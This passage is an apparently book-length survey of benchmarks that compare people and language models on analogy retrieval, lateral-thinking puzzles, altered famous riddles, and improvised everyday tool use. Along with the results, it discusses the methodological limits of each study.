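People have to search through far more than three stories in memory. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a larger test, *AnaloBench*, from 340 short items that they wrote and edited themselves, most of them a single sentence. They sorted the items into 47 groups, each with a shared pattern. One group contains "You can't pour from an empty cup" and "A fallen tree cannot provide shade", since in both, something depleted or fallen can no longer provide for others. The writers avoided repeating topics and words within a group so that a model could not find the match from its wording. They also had to use three random words in each new sentence, which made the analogies more inventive.

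GPT-4 then expanded every item into versions of about 10 and 30 sentences, which keep the shared pattern but add detail around it.

In the easier task, the solver sees one story and chooses the best match from four others. Guessing would score 25%.

| Solver | 1 sentence | 10 sentences | 30 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0% | 72.5% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 66.5% | 60.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.3% | 46.4% | 30.8% |
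| Claude 2 | 68.2% | 30.2% | 25.9% |

The human scores cover only 30 of the longest problems, which three people answered separately before settling their disagreements by discussion. It is unclear how far GPT-4 trailed them on these problems, because the table implies a gap of 12.6 percentage points while the paper's introduction gives 28.8. The effect of length is much clearer for the weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, which scored close to chance on the longest stories.

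In the harder task, which is closer to recall, the model sees one story and has to list the ten best matches from a bank of 200. Ye and colleagues gave this task to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 because few models at the time could take in so much text. GPT-4 Turbo did clearly better than chance when the stories were one sentence long, but in most other cases both models did little better than chance.

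This is good evidence that a model could recognize an analogy among four candidates and still fail to find one in a large bank of stories. It does not show that people would do better, because Ye and colleagues did not give people the harder task. The reading would have taken too long and cost too much, since the bank of 30-sentence stories runs to about 110,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. That length may also have caused much of the model's difficulty. GPT-4 Turbo had some success with the bank of single sentences, which was only about 4,000 tokens long.

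Both models date from 2023, so their scores provide little evidence about the models of 2025 and 2026. A reasoning model could summarize the pattern in each story and then compare the summaries, much as people benefit from remembering a story's principle rather than its plot. It would still have an advantage over the students who missed the fortress analogy, because it is told that there is an analogy to find.

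### Asking a model for its own examples

AnaloBench tests whether a model can find a match in its prompt, which is different from remembering one. The benchmark deliberately leaves out what the model learned in training, its closest equivalent to a person's long-term memory, because researchers cannot know exactly what a model has stored.

In 2023, Yasunaga and colleagues proposed analogical prompting, a method of prompting a language model to recall a few problems relevant to a new one, write them out with their solutions, and only then solve the new problem. Given a question about the area of a square on a grid, for example, a model might first work through other problems about coordinates and areas. On mathematics and programming problems, this worked better than telling the model to think step by step. It also did not require people to write worked examples for the prompt.

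In *Relevant or Random* (2024), Qin and colleagues tested whether the examples a model writes before solving a problem help because they are analogous to it. They asked models to write irrelevant examples instead, and on some tasks these helped just as much or more. Models did better on school mathematics problems after writing questions and answers about biology than after writing relevant mathematics problems. The correctness of the examples mattered more than their relevance.

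If a biology question helps a model with arithmetic, the model cannot be transferring a method from one to the other. The examples may instead lead it to set out its answer carefully. School mathematics is a poor test of the benefits of analogy, because a model that already knows the method gains little from a reminder. The students with the tumour problem, by contrast, lacked a method, and the fortress story supplied one. A stronger test of analogical prompting would use problems that a model cannot solve until it finds the right source, and would check whether the examples it generates share the problem's important relations or only its subject.

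## Lateral thinking and puzzles where the obvious reading is wrong

The students who missed the fortress analogy lacked a method for treating the tumour. In other problems, the obstacle is a wrong assumption about the situation. Suppose a car with broken headlights is travelling along a road where none of the street lights work. A black dog is standing in the road, yet the driver sees it in time to turn. The driver can see the dog because it is daytime, and the story puzzles only readers who assume it is night.

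Psychologists call a puzzle whose obvious reading is wrong an insight problem. That reading adds an assumption that rules out the answer, so working harder within it doesn't help. Once the solver drops the assumption, the answer is usually obvious, and people often say it came to them suddenly.

### How practice can hide an easy answer

A misleading assumption can come from habit as well as from wording. In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out a target amount of water using three jars of known sizes. In one problem, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solver can fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice, leaving 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units in B.

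Luchins set several problems in a row that this method solves, and then some that have an easier solution:

| A | B | C | Target | Practised method, B − A − 2C | Easier method, A − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 (fails) |
| 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 (fails) | 25 |

Most people who had practised the long method kept using it for problems like the second, while people without the practice usually found the short one. The long method gives the wrong amount for the third problem, and some of the practised solvers could not solve it, even though it takes only a single subtraction.

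Reusing a method that has just worked is normally sensible, and it becomes a handicap only when the problem changes. Psychologists call this handicap the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. Functional fixedness, the tendency to see only an object's usual use, is a related obstacle.

### Whether lateral thinking is a separate ability

The physician and author Edward de Bono introduced the term "lateral thinking" in 1967 for an indirect approach to problems, which he contrasted with step-by-step "vertical" thinking. One of his examples was the puzzle of joining nine dots, arranged in a square, with four straight lines without lifting the pen. Anyone who assumes that the lines must stay inside the square cannot solve it. Researchers who test language models mostly use the term for this kind of step, dropping an assumption that comes from the obvious reading of a problem.

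There is little evidence that lateral thinking is a separate ability. To show that it is, researchers would have to find that people who are good at one kind of lateral puzzle tend to be good at others, even after controlling for general intelligence and vocabulary. De Bono's books mainly taught techniques and did little to test whether such an ability exists.

The label is also hard to apply consistently. In *CresOWLve*, Ismayilzada, Cuomao and colleagues (2026) had a language model label puzzles by the kind of thinking they required, and two of the researchers then labelled a sample. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.91 for metaphors and 0.87 for puns, but only 0.42 for lateral thinking. It is therefore safer to assume that the tests below measure performance on particular puzzles rather than one underlying skill.

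### BRAINTEASER and its reworded versions

*BRAINTEASER* (Jiang, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) uses a puzzle to show how an assumption blocks an answer. A cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays two days and rides out on Wednesday. The dates contradict each other if Wednesday is a day of the week, but not if it is the name of the cowboy's horse.

The test is multiple choice, and the last option is always "none of the above". Two wrong answers here are that the cowboy spends the two days in bed and that Friday and Saturday are holidays. Each changes some other detail of the story but leaves the contradiction in place.

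Jiang and colleagues took the puzzles from public websites, so a model could have been trained on them. They therefore added two new versions of each puzzle, one that rewords the question and one that uses the same trick in a new story. In one such story, a pilot takes off on Tuesday, flies for 48 hours and lands on Tuesday (the plane is named Tuesday). They did the same with puzzles about the letters in words, such as which cheese is "made" backwards (Edam).

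| Solver | Sentence puzzles | All three versions right | Word puzzles | All three versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 24% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| ChatGPT (2023) | 63% | 40% | 53% | 29% |
| People | 92% | 89% | 92% | 90% |

ChatGPT was much less consistent than people across versions of the same puzzle. But on sentence puzzles it did better on the new stories (68%) than on the originals (61%), which one would not expect if it had merely memorized the answers. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the new stories were easier. ChatGPT could also have learned the trick itself, since a day of the week that turns out to be a name is an old joke.

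The human scores come from three expert annotators, who answered a sample of 102 questions. They chose each answer from four options, which is much easier than thinking of it themselves. In a small trial without the options, people's answers earned an average of 2.64 on a five-point scale and the models' answers earned 2.62. The large human advantage in the table may therefore be weak evidence that people are better at finding the trick unaided.

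Extra training on everyday facts made an older model, RoBERTa, worse at the sentence puzzles. Its score fell from 43% to 39% with one training method and to 11%, well below chance, with another. This fits the idea that ordinary associations get in the way of solving these puzzles. But the second method raised its score on word puzzles from 21% to 30%, so at least in this model, the two kinds of "lateral" puzzle did not depend on the same thing.

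### Misleading clues on the Only Connect wall

In the British quiz show *Only Connect*, teams sort 16 clues into four groups of four. The writers choose clues that seem to belong together but don't. One puzzle includes Churchill, Marx and Castro, which look like part of a group of historical figures, but Castro belongs with Canal Street, Chelsea and Darlinghurst in a group of gay neighbourhoods.

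Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, collected the walls and watched every episode to record how the show's contestants did. They relate the walls to laboratory experiments in which people solved fewer word-association problems after seeing misleading words. To test whether misleading clues also hurt models, they made two easier sets of walls. In one, they shuffled whole groups between walls, so that the groups on a wall were no longer chosen to interfere with each other. In the other, they built new groups from synonyms and simple categories in a dictionary database.

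| Solver and walls | Walls solved, out of 494 | Groups found, out of 1,976 |
|---|---|---|
| Contestants, original walls | 285 | 1,405 |
| GPT-4, original walls | 7 | 272 |
| GPT-4, shuffled groups | 68 | 655 |
| GPT-4, dictionary groups | 471 | 1,926 |

These are GPT-4's best results across the different numbers of solved examples that the researchers put in the prompt. The shuffled walls are the better comparison with the originals because they require the same knowledge. GPT-4 solved almost ten times as many of the shuffled walls, which is good evidence that misleading clues were part of its difficulty. It still failed on 86% of them, so misleading clues were not its only difficulty. Some groups also require specialized British knowledge, such as the names of women who have been DJs on Radio 1. The dictionary groups removed both that requirement and the misleading clues, so GPT-4's high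 score on them doesn't show how much each change helped.

The contestants also had the advantages of playing in teams and being told at once whether a group of four was correct. GPT-4 had to give all four groups in a single short answer, with almost no room for working. It could not try a group, notice that the remaining clues made no sense and start again. A reasoning model can do this, so GPT-4's seven walls are a poor guide to how models perform in 2026.

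### Situation puzzles

Some lateral thinking puzzles leave out so much that the solver has to ask questions. In a traditional example, a man walks into a bar and asks for water, the barman points a gun at him, and the man says "thank you" and leaves. Players may ask only yes-or-no questions. They might learn that the man was not thirsty and that the barman meant to help, and eventually work out that the fright cured the man's hiccups.

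Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-eval-Strong*, turned this game into a test in which one language model asks the questions and another acts as judge. Unlike multiple choice, this format tests whether a solver can discover that its assumption is wrong. For example, a player has reason to ask whether the man was thirsty only after noticing that this was an assumption.

The researchers also played through one randomly chosen puzzle and added it to the models' prompts before other tests. The models then did better on BRAINTEASER and on a set of riddles. Chen and colleagues conclude that the game brings out lateral thinking. A simpler explanation is that the example cued the models to look for a trick. If so, the improvement would not carry over to everyday problems that come without such a cue.

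### CresOWLve: connecting facts from different fields

The puzzles in CresOWLve depend less on tricks of wording. They come from *What? Where? When?*, a Russian quiz game in which teams of six experts have a minute to agree on an answer. In one puzzle, French craftsmen gave Thomas Jefferson a present made from African materials. Two pieces are missing, perhaps because someone removed them to avoid embarrassing the representative of a young republic. The solver has to work out that the present was a chess set and the missing pieces are the two kings. One model correctly identified the materials as ebony and ivory, but connected Africa with slavery and answered "chains and shackles".

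Ismayilzada and colleagues tested models on 2,061 such puzzles, in the original Russian and in English translation. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the official one:

| Model | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 53% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 68% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 76% | 86% |

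Reasoning before answering made a large difference to GPT-5.4. Gemini, at least, probably scored higher in Russian partly because it had memorized some of the puzzles. Ismayilzada and colleagues took 580 puzzles that Gemini had solved only in Russian and asked it to pick the original wording from among slightly altered copies. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Models might fail these puzzles because they don't know the facts or because they don't connect them. To distinguish these causes, the researchers compared the puzzles with 352 questions from the same game that mainly test factual knowledge. When difficulty ratings were matched, every model did worse on the creative puzzles. In English, the gap ranged from 6 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 17 for Mistral Large 3. This comparison is suggestive, but the two sets ask about different facts, and people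 did not always agree with GPT-4o about which questions were creative. The most direct test would supply the facts and ask only for the connection, but the researchers did not do this with the main set.

The number of facts a puzzle required did not predict how hard it was, which also suggests that lack of knowledge was not the main problem. The researchers had a model classify the wrong answers, and it found that most of the leading models missed a connection or misread a clue more often than they invented a fact or identified the wrong book or person.

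In a small pilot, researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash puzzles that presented the same facts in plain and disguised forms. When asked plainly who had received the Gerty Spies Award and the August Bebel Prize, Gemini correctly named the undercover journalist Günter Wallraff. The disguised version described a man who masks himself to unmask the world, and replaced the names of the prizes with hints about Spies and Bebel. Gemini answered "Subcomandante Marcos", the masked Mexican rebel. The researchers started with 100 people and kept the seven puzzles that Gemini solved in plain form but failed in disguise. These puzzles show that a model can recall the facts and still miss the connection, but they cannot show how often this happens, because the researchers selected them for that result.

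Nobody gave the same puzzles to a group of people under controlled conditions. Ismayilzada and colleagues infer a human score of 100% because each puzzle was solved by at least one expert team. But all the other teams may have failed a puzzle that one team solved, so a typical team would score lower, and it is unclear whether it would beat Gemini's 76%.

### Altering a famous riddle

All these tests reward a solver for rejecting the obvious reading. Other researchers have removed the trick from a famous riddle, so that the obvious reading is correct. If a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Monday, there is nothing to explain. A solver who answers that the horse is called Monday has recognized the riddle but missed the change.

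A riddle altered so that its usual answer is wrong separates reasoning from recall better than the original does. A correct answer to the original could come from either, but a solver who gives the usual answer to the altered version has probably remembered it. The altered riddle is a poor test of creativity, though, because its answer is easy and solving it shows only that the solver read the question.

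Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, built a Chinese test called RoR-Bench on this principle. Its 158 pairs of text problems include brainteasers and school mathematics. In one pair, the original has two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. OpenAI's o1 solved 86% of the originals but 30% of the altered problems, and DeepSeek's R1 fell from 86% to 23%. Both are reasoning models, but they did no better on the altered problems than some models that answered directly.

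A model might reasonably treat the change as a typo and answer the original question. To test this, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems were correct and should be read literally. The average gap between original and altered problems shrank only from 52 to 47 percentage points, although o1 improved more than most, to 41%. Treating the changes as typos therefore seems to explain only a small part of the failures.

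Another possibility is that the models could not solve the altered problems even without a famous original to distract them. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) found a way to check this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. One of their 97 puzzles concerns an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The solver must work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

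The chameleons cannot all become the same colour. Each meeting changes the difference between two colours' numbers by either 0 or 3. For all the chameleons to match, the other two colours must both reach zero, so the difference between those two must start as a multiple of 3. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of 3.

Malek and colleagues then changed the 13 purple chameleons to 15, which makes the answer an easy yes, because every purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. Models often reused steps from the proof for the hard version and got the easy one wrong. The researchers also rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles in new settings. The chameleons became football supporters, with 31 for Spurs, 31 for Arsenal and 49 for Chelsea. When supporters of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. Every model, including the reasoning models,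 did better on the rewritten puzzles. Since the logic had not changed, this is strong evidence that the resemblance to a famous puzzle was causing mistakes.

Smaller models have the same weakness. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested five small open models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, and the models solved between 22% and 50% of the variants. Telling the models not to make assumptions or use outside knowledge raised each score by 5 to 10 percentage points.

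### Whether people fall for altered riddles too

A common reply is that people also skim. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people say two, even though they know the ark was Noah's. Participants in Luchins's experiments used a practised method on a problem it did not fit, much as the models did with the chameleons. On this view, answering from memory is a normal shortcut and not evidence of anything specific to machines.

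In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave 30 famous riddles and an altered version of each to nine models and 100 people. Each person answered three famous riddles and three altered ones.

| Solver | Famous riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
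| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

Most of the models tended to see tricks in riddles that had none. When the models got an altered riddle wrong, they had looked for a trick 91% of the time. People instead tended to miss the trick when there was one, and rarely invented one.

The researchers also tested how well each model had memorized the riddles by giving it the first 40% of the words and asking it to complete the rest word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This pattern is hard to explain if the models were working out each answer from scratch.

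However, these results do not fully resolve the point about skimming. The participants sat in a quiet room with no time limit, so they had little reason to skim. Fascendini and colleagues also left out answers from people who already knew the riddle. Most of the remaining participants probably had no remembered answer to mislead them, whereas the models had seen at least some of the riddles many times. A fairer comparison would use people who know the originals well, and Luchins's results suggest that such people would make more mistakes.

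The models had a handicap too, because they ran without extended reasoning and had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the scores do not show how they would do with time to check their first idea. Yan and colleagues found in early 2025 that extra time helped little, but they tested much older reasoning models.

Fascendini and colleagues consider another defence, that it is sensible to guess there is a trick because nearly every question worded like a riddle has one. That would justify expecting a trick at the start, but not still expecting one after reading that the cowboy arrived on Sunday, stayed one night and left on Monday. The human participants read the same riddle-like wording and usually gave the plain answer.

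A correct answer to a famous riddle would be weak evidence of lateral thinking, in a person or a model, even if people who knew the riddles did as badly as the models. Remembering the riddles also doesn't make the mistake unavoidable. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reproduced 43% of them almost word for word, but Gemini solved more than twice as many of the altered versions as Claude did.

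## Everyday problems that need objects used in unusual ways

Functional fixedness leads people to overlook unusual uses for ordinary objects. The best-known demonstration comes from Karl Duncker, who also devised the tumour problem. In the usual version, people receive a candle, a box of thumbtacks and some matches, and must fix the candle to a wall so that no wax drips onto the table below.

The solution to Duncker's candle problem is to tip out the tacks, pin the empty box to the wall and stand the candle in it. He found that people solved the problem more often when they were given the same objects with the tacks beside the box instead of in it. People who see a box full of tacks think of it as a container, and it doesn't occur to them that it could be a shelf.

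### From a goal to a working plan

An affordance is an action that an object's physical properties make possible. A cardboard box affords holding things because it has a floor and sides, and it affords hanging on a wall because a tack can pierce cardboard. A solver who thinks in these terms could work through the candle problem in four steps:

1. State what the goal requires. Something has to hold the candle up against the wall, and something has to catch the wax.
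2. List what each object affords. The tacks can pin thin material to the wall. The matches can light the candle and melt some of its wax, which sticks to things as it cools. The box can hold objects, catch drips and hang from tacks.
3. Find a match. The box meets both requirements at once.
4. Check that the plan works physically. The tacks have to bear the weight of the box and the candle, and the flame has to stay clear of the cardboard.

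Functional fixedness limits the affordances a solver considers, so the solver never thinks of using the box as a shelf. Listing unusual uses for an object is also a separate creativity test, but in a practical problem a use counts only if it serves the goal. A solver can also misjudge whether a plan would physically work, as GPT-3 did when it proposed elaborate but unworkable ways of moving gumballs.

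### Making the MacGyver problems

*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) presents 1,683 practical problems and shares its name with a television hero who improvises gadgets from whatever is at hand. GPT-4 wrote the problems in three rounds. It first wrote a simple problem about a particular place or activity, such as a hotel room or a camping trip, then ruled out an earlier solution by adding details about the objects, and finally added objects that were unlikely to help.

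In one problem, someone building a snowman has lost their gloves. A pair of thick wool socks is available and would make good mittens, but the socks are damp and would make the builder's hands colder. The solver has to find another solution using a litre of just-boiled water, a thermos, a snow scoop, a small shovel, a hairbrush and a plastic lid.

To check whether the extra rounds made the problems harder, the researchers tested GPT-4 on 200 of them at each stage. The share of its answers that were both workable and efficient fell from 39% to 25%, so the problems did become harder for GPT-4. But GPT-4 had also written the problems, and its revisions ruled out solutions it had already produced, so the collection may be harder for GPT-4 than for a solver that tends to produce different solutions.

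Three people checked each finished problem. They judged 1,306 to be solvable, and 82% of those require using an object in an unusual way. The other 377 have no solution, because ruling out solutions one by one can eliminate them all. Tian and colleagues kept these problems to test whether solvers would notice that they were unsolvable.

In one example labelled unsolvable, someone at a food-truck park wants to reheat a takeaway meal using a car engine, thin foil that tears easily, a rock, a can of soda and a cloth bag. The official explanation is that the engine is the only source of heat and is not safe to cook on. Some drivers do heat food on their engines, so "unsolvable" here partly means that the checkers thought the available solution was unreasonable.

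### A good answer and a bad one

Tian and colleagues used the candle problem to teach people how to judge answers. They gave three examples:

- Efficient: pin the box to the wall with the tacks, put the candle on it, and fix the candle in place with melted wax.
- Workable but inefficient: melt some wax, use it to stick the candle to the wall, hold the candle until the wax cools, and put the box on the table to catch the drips.
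- Unworkable: attach the candle directly to the wall with the tacks, and place the box on the table below with its base facing the solver.

The flaws in the unworkable answer are easy to miss on a quick reading because the answer addresses both requirements, with one step to hold the candle up and another to catch the wax. But it's unclear how short tacks could hold a thick candle, and a box lying on its side won't hold wax. The solver chose sensible uses for the objects without checking whether they would work.

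In this version of the problem, the box is a separate, empty item, as in Duncker's easier version. MacGyver's problems also list the available objects one by one, which prompts the solver to consider each. This may reduce functional fixedness compared with a real room, where people first have to notice that an object might be useful.

### People and models on MacGyver

The researchers recruited 252 people in the United Kingdom who were new to the task. Each answered up to five problems from a sample of 323, giving about six answers per problem. Seven language models answered the same problems. Three other people then rated each answer. When they disagreed about whether a solution was efficient, the researchers took the lower rating, because a rater who doesn't know the best solution may rate a clumsy one as efficient.

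The table shows the results when each solver gets one answer per problem. For people, the researchers picked one person's answer at random. All percentages are shares of the whole sample.

| Solver | Gave a workable solution | Correctly explained why there was none | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.2% | 9.9% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4 | 60.3% | 2.1% | 62.4% |
| Claude 2 | 36.2% | 16.5% | 52.7% |
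| Llama 2 70B | 35.6% | 5.6% | 41.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.2% | 11.4% | 40.6% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 40.6% | 0.0% | 40.6% |

GPT-4 gave workable solutions slightly more often than people, but people scored higher overall because they were better at recognizing problems that had no solution. Averaging over several answers per problem gives the same pattern, with people at 67.8% and GPT-4 at 63.0%. Tian and colleagues suggest that training GPT-4 to be helpful may have made it less likely to say that a problem could not be solved. Claude 2 did better on the impossible problems, but it also often offered no solution to problems that had one.

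When the researchers counted only the best of several answers to each problem, groups of people reached 98.8% and GPT-4 reached 92.3%. The human figure combines the knowledge of different people, while GPT-4's answers all came from one model. The researchers gave the model four differently worded instructions to make its answers more varied.

People also tended either to solve a problem well or to fail completely, whereas more of GPT-4's answers were partly right or inefficient. People did better on household problems, and GPT-4 did better on gardening, farming and fishing. For example, one problem was to heat a leftover pizza in a hotel room without letting the iron touch it. A person suggested wrapping the pizza in foil and ironing it. GPT-4 also suggested wrapping it in foil, but then heating it with steam from a kettle.

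In another problem, someone has to protect flowers from aphids without pesticide. GPT-4 suggested soaking crushed garlic in water, while one person said they had no idea. But garlic water is a common home remedy for aphids, so GPT-4 may only have had to remember it. A problem that requires using an object in an unusual way can still have a well-known solution.

Tian and colleagues think functional fixedness may explain why people found slightly fewer workable solutions than GPT-4. Their data cannot confirm this, because people may have failed for lack of knowledge, such as how to repel aphids, rather than lack of flexibility. To test for functional fixedness, they would have had to present the same object with and without its usual use on display, as Duncker did.

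### What went wrong in GPT-4's answers

The researchers examined 200 of GPT-4's unworkable solutions and sorted the mistakes. A solution could contain more than one.

| Mistake | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Using an object in a way that is physically impossible | Stapling duct tape onto broken glasses | 42.4% |
| Taking steps that don't achieve the goal | Cutting up a comforter to save space when packing | 17.7% |
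| Using an object that isn't available | | 16.9% |
| Misjudging sizes or positions | Putting a shoe box inside a DVD case | 10.8% |
| Ignoring a stated condition | | 9.5% |

Most of these plans fail the physical check. Cutting up a comforter, for example, ruins it, and the pieces take up as much room as the whole did. Neither GPT-4 nor the human solvers could see or touch the objects, as Tian and colleagues point out, but the humans had handled similar objects all their lives.

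The researchers tried two prompting methods to help models avoid such mistakes, each strengthening one step of the process. In the first, the model listed what each object could be used for and discarded the useless objects before planning. In the second, it wrote a plan, checked whether each step was physically possible, and revised the plan until it found nothing more to change.

On 180 solvable problems, checking the plan reduced GPT-4's unworkable answers by 9.7 percentage points but increased its efficient answers by only 2.2. Listing affordances reduced unworkable answers by 4.3 points and increased efficient ones by 6.5. This makes sense because checking can remove a bad step, while a better list of affordances can suggest a better plan.

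Listing affordances also helped Claude 2 and a smaller version of Llama 2, but checking their plans did not. Checking can only help a model that can distinguish good steps from bad ones. Whenever the researchers told Llama 2 to check its plan, it labeled the plan mistaken and changed it, even when nothing was wrong.

### Children choosing a substitute tool

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, gave people and language models the simpler task of choosing a substitute for a missing tool. In one problem, someone has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve, and the options are a coffee lid, a plant pot and a succulent. The plant pot can insulate the cup, although it has nothing to do with coffee. The lid goes with coffee but would not protect the person's hand, and the succulent is irrelevant.

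For comparison, the researchers also asked which object went best with the usual tool, where the expected answer was the coffee lid. They tested 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults:

| Question | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Which object goes best with the usual tool? | 88.4% | 84.9% |
| Which object could replace it? | 85.2% | 95.7% |

The models tested, which included GPT-3.5 and an early Claude, were almost as good as people at the first question but much worse at the second, where they tended to choose the coffee lid again. In another problem, the solver has to draw a circle using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The solver can trace round the base of the teapot, but the models often chose the ruler. The website Big Think reports that GPT-4 came closest to the children, with 76%.

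Yiu and colleagues conclude that language models imitate rather than innovate. They compare the models to writing, print and libraries, which pass on what people already know. In an article from the Association for Psychological Science, *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, Yiu calls the models "a new form of library or search engine". On this view, innovation requires learning how the world works by perceiving and acting on it, as children do but models trained on text do not.

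They support this with a second task, in which children experimented with a toy machine to find out which blocks made it light up. When the researchers described in words what the children had observed to several models, the models had trouble working out which blocks mattered.

GPT-4's score counts against the general claim. It chose the useful object 76% of the time, even when an object with a closer association was available, while guessing among three options would give 33%. If imitation from text can get a model that far, the remaining gap may reflect how good a particular model is rather than a limit on what text can teach. People have also written a great deal about pots, heat and tracing round things, and a model could learn from those descriptions how such objects behave.

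However, a model could also have read somebody's tip about drawing a circle with a teapot, in which case a right answer would not show innovation in Yiu's sense. A right answer from a child who had seen a parent do it would not show innovation either. The researchers could check neither every child's experience nor a model's training data.

The task is also a narrow test of innovation for both children and models. It offers the plant pot as one of three options, so the solver only has to recognize a good substitute, which would be easier than finding one in a kitchen full of objects.

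The paper's abstract says more cautiously that machines "may need more" than large amounts of language and image data. The published version, *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), keeps that wording. The experiments support this claim better than they support a sharp division between imitation and innovation.

### Escape rooms

In MacGyver, the solver knows the goal and sees all the objects at the start. *EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2024) removes both advantages by using text versions of escape-room games. The player has to get out, but doesn't know which puzzles they must solve to do it. They can move between locations, examine things, pick up tools, enter codes, combine two tools or use a tool on something.

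In one puzzle, the player has a pestle, chalk and tape in a room with a dirty mirror. The solution is to grind the chalk with the pestle, put the powder on the mirror and blow off the excess. This reveals a fingerprint, which the player lifts with the tape and uses to open a safe. GPT-4o instead suggested drawing on the mirror with the chalk, wiping it with the pestle, and taping loose pieces of the mirror in place, which gave each object a separate use but missed how they worked together.

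The researchers built 36 game settings at three levels of difficulty. A player that took 50 actions in a row without making progress received a hint stating exactly where to go and what to do.

| Player | Hints per game | Actions per game | Progress before the first hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 258 | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.0 | 690 | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 10.3 | 724 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.5 | 982 | 19% |

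The shortest possible solution took 108 actions on average. The hint and action counts are related, because a model received each hint only after 50 actions without progress. Such actions account for more than 500 of GPT-4o's 724.

Qian and colleagues interpret the gap as a lack of creativity, but the models also had a poor memory, because the software around them kept a record of only their last ten steps. A person who found a locked box, explored for a while and then picked up a key could remember the box, but a model might have lost all record of it. All the models also repeated actions that had just failed, which has little to do with finding unusual uses for objects.

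The researchers then gave the models a running list of unsolved tasks and failed attempts. At the middle level of difficulty, the list alone reduced the hints GPT-4o needed from 9.8 to 6.8 per game. Prompting it to think of uses for each new tool, without the list, reduced them to 7.2. With both, it needed 5.0. Much of the original gap therefore came from poor record-keeping, though the prompts about tools also helped.

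Even with both aids, GPT-4o took 453 actions per game across all difficulty levels, compared with 258 for people. Nearly all the human players had been to escape rooms before, on average more than five times, so they knew what kinds of tricks to expect. Some puzzles involve working out codes rather than using objects, so the scores don't measure only creative tool use.

### Choosing the right object and the right part

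A solver might pick a useful object for a bad reason. Someone who says a key could open a sealed parcel may have noticed that the key's tip is rigid and sharp enough to cut tape, or may just associate keys with opening things. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish these reasons by requiring solvers to name the part of the object they would use and explain how to use it.

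They used GPT-5.2 to describe about 3,800 household objects at four levels. For the key, the description might run:

key → tip → rigid and sharp → can cut or pry open a parcel

An object's properties include its current state as well as its shape and material. The researchers treat an empty vacuum-cleaner bag and a full one as different objects because the empty bag can store things and the full one can serve as a cushion.

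To make each task, the researchers started with one of these uses and had GPT-5.2 write a situation that called for it. GPT-5.2 also compared the intended answer with other parts of the same object and with the other objects in the scene. The researchers left out any alternative that GPT-5.2 judged better than the intended answer or too similar in quality to rank. This produced about 14,000 tasks, each with one official answer. The solver reads descriptions of all the objects and chooses an object and a part.

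| Solver | Right object | Right object and part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 62.5% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5% | 16.7% |
| Average of ten models | 51.5% | 19.1% |
| People, on 100 tasks | 45.0% | 14.6% |

When a model named the right object and part, another language model rated its explanation of how to use them. Qwen3-32B was better at finding the official answer, but GPT-5.2's explanations scored higher for relying on the right physical properties, with 3.9 on a five-point scale compared with 3.0 for Qwen.

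Qian and colleagues conclude that creative tool use remains a major challenge for language models. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the ten people they tested, who had backgrounds in science or engineering, did worse than the average model. The researchers explain that people found it tiring to keep track of so many objects, parts and properties from written descriptions. That is plausible, but models also did worse when there were more objects to consider, so the same difficulty may have lowered the models' scores too.

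The official answer may also be only one of several good ones. When GPT-5.2 chose the wrong object, the judging model still rated its plans 4.3 out of 5 for feasibility on average, compared with 4.4 when GPT-5.2 chose the right object and part.

The judging model preferred the official answer in nearly every case, most often on the grounds that the tested model had chosen a physically unsuitable object. But it had already been given GPT-5.2's reasons for favouring the official answer, so its comparisons were not an independent check. Human reviewers rated the official answers 3.6 out of 5 for persuasiveness.

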